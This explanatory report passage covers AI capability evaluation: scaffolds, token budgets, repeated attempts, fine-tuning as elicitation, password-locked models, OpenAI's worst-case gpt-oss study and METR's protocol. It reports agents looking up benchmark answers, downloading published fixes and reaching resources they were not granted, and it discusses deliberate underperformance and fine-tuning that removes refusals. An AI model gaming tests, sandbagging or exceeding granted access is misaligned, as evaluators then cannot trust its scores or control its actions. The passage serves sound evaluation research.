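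No scaffold was consistently best in Liu and Han's study. On the larger set of 445 tasks, the results ruled out a gap of more than five points in eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds. The clear differences depended on the model. OpenCode trailed with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the hardest tasks it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Costs varied more than scores. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task with Claude Code as with OpenCode, with no detectable improvement.

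*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three other models on 642 software tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Here too, the scaffold mainly affected the number of tokens used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

Scaffolds matter much more for some other kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues tested four models in four scaffolds, with four attempts per task. On LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over very long records, all four models did best with the Codex CLI scaffold. MiniMax M3 averaged 87% with Codex CLI and 13% with Pi CLI. On 45 software repairs, however, MiniMax M3 scored 31% with Codex CLI and 63% with OpenCode. These gaps are far larger than the differences between repeated runs.

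Many of the very low scores probably reflect a poor connection between model and scaffold more than a lack of ability. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal link to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly low score should therefore read the run's record before concluding that the model can't do the task.

The scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, though the second estimate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

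A scaffold that does too much can hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varied how much of the critical work the software handled. When the scaffold handled all of it and the models only filled in templates, they tied. When the models had to manage everything themselves, including what to do after a fault, their scores spread out. A company that will use the fully automated version may not care which model it buys, but the tie is weak evidence of what the models can do elsewhere.

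### Success against token budget

An agent's score also depends on how long it may keep working. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used one simple scaffold and gave each run between 5 million and 100 million tokens, often far more than usual. To find the score at a smaller budget, they counted any task the agent had not solved within that budget as a failure. One long run therefore gives scores for all the smaller budgets too, provided the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

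The table shows the average gain for six models on five benchmarks when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the new limit. The budgets rose by very different factors, so the last column gives the gain per doubling.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | New limit | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 |
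| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Terminal-Bench's gain from a larger budget looks small because the limit rose by less than half. It gained nearly as much per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing time helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code. Medical answers can't be checked this way, and HealthBench gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens.

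On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. At three points per doubling, going from 40% to 55% takes 32 times as many tokens, and reaching 70% takes 1,024 times as many. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off among models released up to February 2026. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, the performance of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April 2026, did level off on this attack, but only after it had completed most of the steps.

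A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, or a little more slowly. A low limit therefore shortens the measured time horizon. For the strongest models on cybersecurity tasks, the horizon at 80% reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects estimates of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

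Spending tokens on longer reasoning before each action helps less reliably. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Those models date from 2025, and for the Claude models "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on a newer model, more reasoning never lowered accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, and on one set of competition problems it raised accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. But when the model worked as a coding agent in three different scaffolds, more reasoning made the runs longer and was only weakly related to accuracy. Perhaps an agent that can run a test gains more from the result than from further reasoning.

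### Repeated attempts

Evaluators can also spend a budget on several separate attempts. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an agent has a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 give 90%. An agent that usually fails can therefore be a serious threat if the attacker loses nothing when it fails.

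The formula no longer holds if one attempt affects the next. For example, a failed login may lock an account, or an agent that can see its earlier answers may repeat them. Several attempts can also fail for the same reason, such as a website being down on the day of the test.

Evaluators should also apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results, because putting an average over many tasks into the formula can overstate the success rate. Suppose an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Its average is 50%, from which the formula predicts a 94% success rate with four attempts, but the true figure stays at 50%. For real agents, the true figure falls between the average and the prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' data, MiniMax M3 with OpenCode solved 62.8% of the software repairs on average. The formula predicts that it would solve 98% at least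 once in four attempts, but it solved 82%.

One success in ten attempts is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a patient given ten different pieces of medical advice may not know which to follow. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit answers repeatedly within a run, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Even the 9-point gain depends on someone picking out the correct answer, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

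With a fixed token budget, more attempts mean fewer tokens for each. Suppose one long run succeeds 60% of the time. If a run with a tenth of the tokens succeeds 20% of the time, ten short runs are better, with an 89% chance of at least one success. If the short run succeeds only 5% of the time, that chance falls to 40% and the long run is better. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into ten raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

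### Agents that find another route to the answer

Tools and time also give an agent more ways to get a high score without doing the task. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents on a web-research benchmark had looked up the benchmark's answers online. They also discarded one scaffold's results because its prompt contained test items. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that in 2026 some agents under test reached resources their evaluators had not granted them, so the evaluators did not measure the configuration they intended to.

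## How fine-tuning changes what a model can do

Unlike prompts, tools and computing time, fine-tuning changes the network itself. If a model scores higher afterwards, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have taught a new one. The difference matters for safety because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes more information. Testing the model before training often doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the model fails in both.

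### What the training does

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model worked answers and adjust the parameters so that it assigns those answers a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and the training makes the better ones more likely. A common method called GRPO takes a group of answers to the same problem and gives answer i the weight

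Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, stress the consequence: the model learns nothing from the problems it never solves.

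Either kind of training can change all the parameters or only a few. A popular shortcut, LoRA, freezes each large matrix of parameters and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, the smallest version of LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers.

### Eliciting and teaching

A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, so strictly speaking it can already produce nearly every correct answer. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore focus on the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice, with limited sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. Training that makes behaviours within this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation, or teaching.

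Their mathematics shows why elicitation can look like a leap. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is a new probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

If right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148. This raises a model's accuracy from 1% to 60%, but a model that was right once in a million attempts reaches only about 0.015% and will still look incapable.

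Li and Liu argue that supervised fine-tuning can add new abilities, because worked answers from a stronger model can contain methods that the student would never have found. They also argue that reinforcement learning may only amplify existing abilities when there is a strong penalty for departing from the original model. A model's accessible support, meaning the set of outputs it can practically reach within a given budget, grows with that budget, as the budgeted maximum does.

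### How little training is enough

If very little training produces a large gain, the model probably had the ability already. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* applied this idea by limiting how many parameters training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it.

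In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. The starting figure is doubtful, since a table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2%, a result taken from another study. But across six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full training, so training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Since 26 bytes can hold very little new mathematics, the training must mostly have changed how the model used what it had already learned.

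The number of changed parameters is only a rough guide to how much a model has learned. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation*, setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero can match full fine-tuning in the largest models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. In a model of that size, this is still up to about four million weights, and the choice of which ones to delete can carry far more information than 13 numbers.

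How much training a model needs also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the 13 parameters with supervised fine-tuning, the GSM8K score rose only to 83%. They suggest that a model learning from worked answers has to absorb irrelevant details of wording along with the method, while a reward indicates what is relevant. Needing a lot of training is therefore weak evidence that a model lacked an ability, because a different method might have needed much less.

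Donoway and colleagues measure the information itself. Before each training example, they record how surprised the model is by the correct label, in bits. A label to which the model gave a probability of one-eighth costs 3 bits. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σ (cost of label i before training on it − average cost of a new label after training).

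Excess description length (EDL) measures how much a model has absorbed from training that helps it with new examples. Suppose five labels take 3, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 bits to encode as the model trains, 7 bits in total, and a new label takes 0.4 bits with the finished model. At that rate five labels would take 2 bits, so the EDL is 5 bits. If the labels are random, EDL is near zero however long the training lasts, because memorising them doesn't help with new ones.

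When training elicits an ability, each extra example adds less to the measure than the one before, but when training teaches a new ability, the amount per example can rise at first as the model collects pieces that are useful only together. Donoway and colleagues also turned one case into the other. After they taught models a skill such as multiplication, training on a related task that had previously looked like teaching now looked like elicitation, with information thresholds 10 to 100 times lower. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters added the missing ability themselves. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension and finds that a few bits from a single example can elicit much of a model's best performance.

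EDL is limited as a test for evaluators because it depends on the training algorithm and so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Learning the expected answer format can also produce a quick early gain that has little to do with the ability being tested, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The same small data set can also have opposite effects on related models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on just 29 written-out solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. An evaluator therefore can't assume from tests on a small model that a larger one in the same family needs as much training.

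### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities

Much of the recent debate about elicitation concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to improve models at mathematics and programming. Researchers usually compare the trained model with its base model, the version before this training, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely, it should raise the score for one attempt but not for hundreds.

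*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

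Training can lower pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, by making both its successes and its failures more consistent. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 10% of attempts, then after training solve one 95% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate in a single attempt rises from 10% to 47.5%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it now solves only one, while the base model would almost certainly have solved both.

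*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model solved after training but had got wrong before it, when always choosing the most likely next token. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded. The study also found that longer training could bring modest improvements. In one run, 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The marking was lenient, so tidier answer formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

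Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain a new ability just by becoming more reliable at steps it can already sometimes do. If a problem needs five independent steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves it in 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, of attempts. They tested this with invented algebraic systems, training models on single operations and testing them on chains of two to five. The success rate on chains closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps.

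Whether the ability in this example is new depends on how rarely a model can succeed and still count as having the ability. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model finds no solution in a large sample, such as 128 attempts. With a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, the untrained model would find at least one solution in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Yue and colleagues, who sometimes sampled far more attempts, could describe the same model as already capable.

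*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) raises a similar question. It describes a model that produced a certain behaviour about 0.5% of the time. The model learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished result, but rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The study presents this as new behaviour, although at the original rate the model would have a 72% chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts. The result is more useful as a warning to evaluators that a failed round of reinforcement learning may only mean that the reward was too sparse.

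Some training does seem to expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, added worked solutions from a teacher for 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 points above the base model's, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new reasoning came partly from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's answers can extend a model's abilities. This result also shows that the two criteria can disagree, because the small amount of data, a few dozen worked solutions, suggests elicitation while the gain in pass@256 suggests teaching.

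Agents may have more room to learn from reinforcement learning than models that only answer questions. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to search for information, using only questions that the original agent solved on some attempts but not all. Training raised the best score at every number of attempts, and the trained agent solved some questions that the original had failed to solve. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), which also studies agents, describes the dispute as still active.

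In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes that how fine-tuning changes what a model can do depends on the base model. Qu suggests measuring, before training, whether the model ever produces a full solution within a feasible number of attempts and whether it can carry out each step when given the steps separately. If the model already produces full solutions, training can amplify them. If it can do the steps but never combines them, it needs help combining them. If it can't do the steps, it has to learn them. Qu has tried this only on artificial tasks with three small models, but an evaluator could use the same measurements to judge how far a failing model is from success.

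Even a good measurement won't always show where a behaviour came from. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that a behaviour that appears after training may have been absent before, merely unlikely, or already present in the original training data. The paper avoids this problem by using a small model trained from scratch on a simple artificial task, a method that can't be applied to a finished commercial model.

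### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Another way to study elicitation is to hide a known ability in a model and see which methods bring it back. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this with models of about 7 billion parameters in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to answer as well as it could if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the better answers without the password. Because they knew the score with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden performance each method recovered. For example, if a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, a method that raises the score without the password to 52% has recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

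Supervised fine-tuning on good answers was very effective at recovering hidden performance. On tasks that required long answers, such as programming, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

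The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their hidden level, even with more examples. This is a problem for tests of very capable models, because evaluators may be unable to write answers as good as the model's own.

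Reinforcement learning without good examples recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining programming errors, as long as the locked model sometimes answered correctly. It did worse in competition mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very poor model. Models locked into producing random tokens did not recover at all, as one would expect, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model produces during training.

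These were small models by today's standards, and later work made the hidden abilities harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) added a kind of lock that disrupts the network's internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability with both kinds of lock. Activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the network's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability behind the new lock. The researchers recommend fine-tuning where evaluators have the access it requires, and they found signs that combining methods helps.

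If a method fails to find a planted ability, the evaluator knows that it can miss abilities of that kind and has no good reason to trust its negative results on ordinary models. A success is harder to generalise. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the hidden task shortly before locking them, which probably made the ability unusually easy to recover. The lock was also a simple rule, whereas a natural ability may stay hidden for reasons that vary with the context. Finally, the weak answers came from a model trained to imitate the strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point.

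Greenblatt and colleagues tested one of these worries by training very small models from scratch with the lock already in place. Unlocking those models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked afterwards, though the number was still small. Natural abilities may therefore be harder to elicit than planted ones, but the experiments don't show how much harder. They also don't show what would happen if a model deliberately underperformed and adapted its behaviour to the test.

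### OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight models

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous others could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could train an existing model much further but could not build an equally good one from scratch.

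They compared the fine-tuned versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability in both areas. The biology comparison also included open-weight models from other developers.

| Tests | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
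| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly above the original gpt-oss, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

Testing only the released model would have been badly misleading on a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a web browser. This looks more like elicitation plus a tool than teaching the model new biology. In cybersecurity, the released model had not refused, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor management of time and tools, which the extra training did little to fix.

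OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The study supports that conclusion for the assumed attacker and the methods of mid-2025. However, Wallace and colleagues note that the true maximum could be higher because their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't add back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They did try other methods in cybersecurity, including supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose the best of several proposed actions, but none added more than four points.

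Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so their study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. The cybersecurity scores also come from an older generation of models and are well behind Claude Mythos Preview's results in AISI's simulated attack.

### Open weights and access for outside evaluators

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can decide who may fine-tune the model and withdraw that option later. Once it publishes the weights, it can't take back the copies, and the range of possible configurations keeps growing. The tests called for in the model card partly account for this by covering a "reasonable range" of modifications that a malicious user could feasibly make, but what is feasible changes over time.

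Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter method, for example, appeared more than a year after the Qwen2.5 models they applied it to. If training on a stronger model's answers can extend a weaker model's abilities, every stronger model released later may also increase what someone can do with the old weights. The budgeted maximum from the first section can therefore rise even if the budget stays the same. A worst-case study should state its date and methods as well as its budget.

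How much an outside evaluator can learn depends on the developer's cooperation. To estimate pass@k, the evaluator needs permission to run each task hundreds of times. To calculate EDL, they need the probabilities the model assigns to each label during training. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning requires the base model, which developers of closed models rarely release. To use fine-tuning, the evaluator must be able to choose the training data and the reward, but a developer's ordinary fine-tuning service may block the data needed to test for dangerous abilities.

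For many purposes, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would help a great deal. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that evaluators can use one such version to test many abilities, whereas training the model to show a particular ability requires fine-tuning it separately for each one. Whether either approach can support an upper bound on what a model can do depends on further assumptions about the model and the training.

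Outside evaluators don't have to ask for most of this access when a model is open-weight, though anyone who modifies and distributes a model may take on legal duties. The evaluators' main constraint is money. Few have millions of dollars to spend on computing for a single study, or training software as good as OpenAI's, so their best score may be well below what a rich attacker could reach.

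## How evaluators search for a model's best performance

Evaluators can test only a small share of a model's possible configurations, so they need a good way to choose which ones to test. They use the term "elicitation" broadly to mean the effort to bring out a model's best performance on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance they found in an evaluation and the best they would reach with a stated amount of further effort.

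METR (2024) published guidelines for systematically searching for a model's best performance, with an example protocol for testing whether AI systems could cause harm autonomously. METR called the collection a beta (version 0.1), had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as reasoned guesses. Many of the test tasks are now too easy for the strongest models, but the order of steps still makes sense.

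### Choosing the threat and the budget

An evaluator first has to specify which harm or use the result is about. METR's example protocol covers systems that could carry out a harmful task from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. It would not detect a model whose advice helps someone engineer a pandemic, so that risk needs separate tests.

The threat also determines which changes to the model the evaluator should consider. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or someone could steal them, the evaluator should include fine-tuning. If the public can only reach the model through the developer's servers, many users will still try prompts and tools that the developer never thought of. According to METR's guidelines, trying to raise the score also makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of its underlying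 abilities.

METR designed the protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. The computing budget for each task is at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. If a task takes a programmer eight hours at $100 an hour, the budget is at least $1,600. A tight budget mostly lowers scores on long tasks, as AISI's experiments with token limits showed.

### Improving the configuration on practice tasks

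The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set, for practice, and a test set. On the development set, the evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and with the best scaffold available. If the model or scaffold has several versions, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts the causes, because some failures reveal much more about the model than others.

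| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or the scaffold cuts off the instructions | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after a serious attempt to fix it in practice |
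| Trade-off | A fix helps here but may do damage elsewhere | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or work on it in practice and then count what remains as a failure |

Errors that always go in the same direction are more likely to be spurious. For example, a model that habitually gives up with most of its budget left probably needs only a reminder or a little training, whereas one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will take has a real weakness in planning. METR also suggests asking whether an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake.

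Practice can stop once the evaluator has dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, it can stop once the evaluator has dealt with the five most important causes.

The sorting depends on which fixes the evaluators can think of, so a failure with "no obvious fix" may still be fixable. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did badly on CORE-Bench Hard with one scaffold, and a careful reader of the failed runs might well have classed many of them as real failures, but switching to Claude Code turned most of them into successes. METR had not tested whether its categories correspond to natural groups of failures.

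### Running the test and reading the failures

The test set contains tasks that the evaluator did not use for tuning. If the score came from the practice tasks, it would partly reflect fixes that work only on those tasks. In principle the evaluator runs the finished configuration on the test set once, although METR's procedure allows evaluators to repair spurious failures and repeat runs to reduce noise.

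How the evaluator treats spurious failures, such as refusals and crashes, can change the score considerably. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 succeed, 10 end in refusals, 5 crash and 45 fail because the model gets the task wrong. The raw score is 40%. Leaving out the refusals and crashes gives 40 out of 85, or 47%, and counting them as successes gives 55%. The highest figure is a sensible choice when testing for a dangerous ability, because an underestimate does more damage than an overestimate, but it would mislead a company choosing a product.

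Scores are noisy, so an evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that a model is below some threshold may find that the confidence interval includes the threshold. METR's protocol then lets the evaluator either treat the model as above the threshold or run all the tasks again until the interval lies below it. Rerunning the tasks requires a statistical correction, because an evaluator who repeats a test and stops at the first favourable result will sometimes succeed by luck. Extra runs also can't correct for a bad scaffold, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same low score.

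Someone then reads every test run that fell short of full marks and writes down why. Some patterns should prompt a closer look. A model that fails many easy tasks was probably poorly elicited, while one that solves a few very hard ones may have guessed. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task could mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes. If the model did much better on the practice tasks than on the test, the evaluator may have tuned it too closely to the practice tasks. If removing or repeating runs clearly lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

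Scores can also be too high, for example because the model memorised a published solution. METR advises evaluators to collect specific evidence of this, such as long verbatim quotations, before excluding a success.

The procedure also needs testing. METR recommends trying it on a reference model whose abilities are well known, and suggests a password-locked model as a harder check.

### Adding a margin

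A measured score is what evaluators achieved with their methods on a particular date. They need to add an allowance for what others might achieve later before comparing the score with a threshold. The scoring formula in METR's protocol shows how a small allowance can change the outcome.

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels according to how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, level 1 covers 4 to 16 minutes, and each further level multiplies the length by four, so that level 6 contains tasks of several weeks' work. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total L. The time horizon in hours is then

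H = 4ᴸ / 60.

If a model solves 100% of the tasks at level 0, 80% at level 1, 50% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and none above that, L is 2.5 and the horizon is 32 minutes. METR proposed one hour as a very conservative threshold. It thought that possessing, using or releasing a model below that threshold, or training a successor with up to four times the compute, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm.

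Suppose the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for L is 2.7, and the evaluators expect six months of better prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points at level 1 and by 15 at both levels 2 and 3. That adds 0.4 to L.

| Score used | L | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 2.5 | 32 minutes |
| With statistical uncertainty | 2.7 | 42 minutes |
| With further elicitation | 2.9 | 56 minutes |
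| With both | 3.1 | 74 minutes |

The model passes the one-hour threshold only when both adjustments are applied. Running more tests would narrow the confidence interval and might bring the model back under the threshold. But it wouldn't show whether 0.4 was a large enough allowance for further elicitation, which is usually the harder number to defend. Past gains vary too much to answer that question, as the mixed results with Claude Code show.

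The one-hour threshold is now mainly an illustration, because the strongest models passed it long ago. A single time horizon can also hide a model's ability to complete much longer tasks. One of METR's hypothetical models has a horizon of 2.8 hours and fails 30% of tasks that take several minutes, but it completes 20% of month-long tasks. An attacker who can try many times may care more about that 20% than about the horizon.

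A real assessment in 2026 came about as close to a threshold as the invented one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Any margin above 1.5% would have taken that indicator past 2. The factor measures research speed rather than a test score, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the indicator was to 2.

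METR's procedure ends with a report that lists the warning signs. In it, the evaluators also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. METR suggests checking both claims afterwards by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what the model later achieves. Over time, these checks would provide evidence for setting a margin.

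### When a low score can serve as an upper bound

Even with a margin, evaluators need a reason to think that their search has not missed much better performance. Redwood Research describes two. The first, which it calls human-bounding elicitation, is that the evaluators are at least as good at getting results from the model as the people who might misuse it. The second, generalization-bounding elicitation, is that their methods can bring out abilities that the model would show in use but not in a test.

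Human-bounding elicitation compares the labour and skill of evaluators with those of potential attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The team probably outnumbers all such attackers, and its members are likely to be more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the attackers probably can't either.

The comparison gets harder once many people have access to the model. Suppose each person who experiments with it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a trick that unlocks a dangerous ability. A team of 100 has about a 1% chance of finding the trick, but among 100,000 users somebody almost certainly will, and may publish it where a lone attacker can read it. Redwood acknowledges that no team can match the whole open-source community, but points out that the team can also use the methods the community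 publishes. That only helps if the team repeats its tests as methods improve and the developer can still restrict the model.

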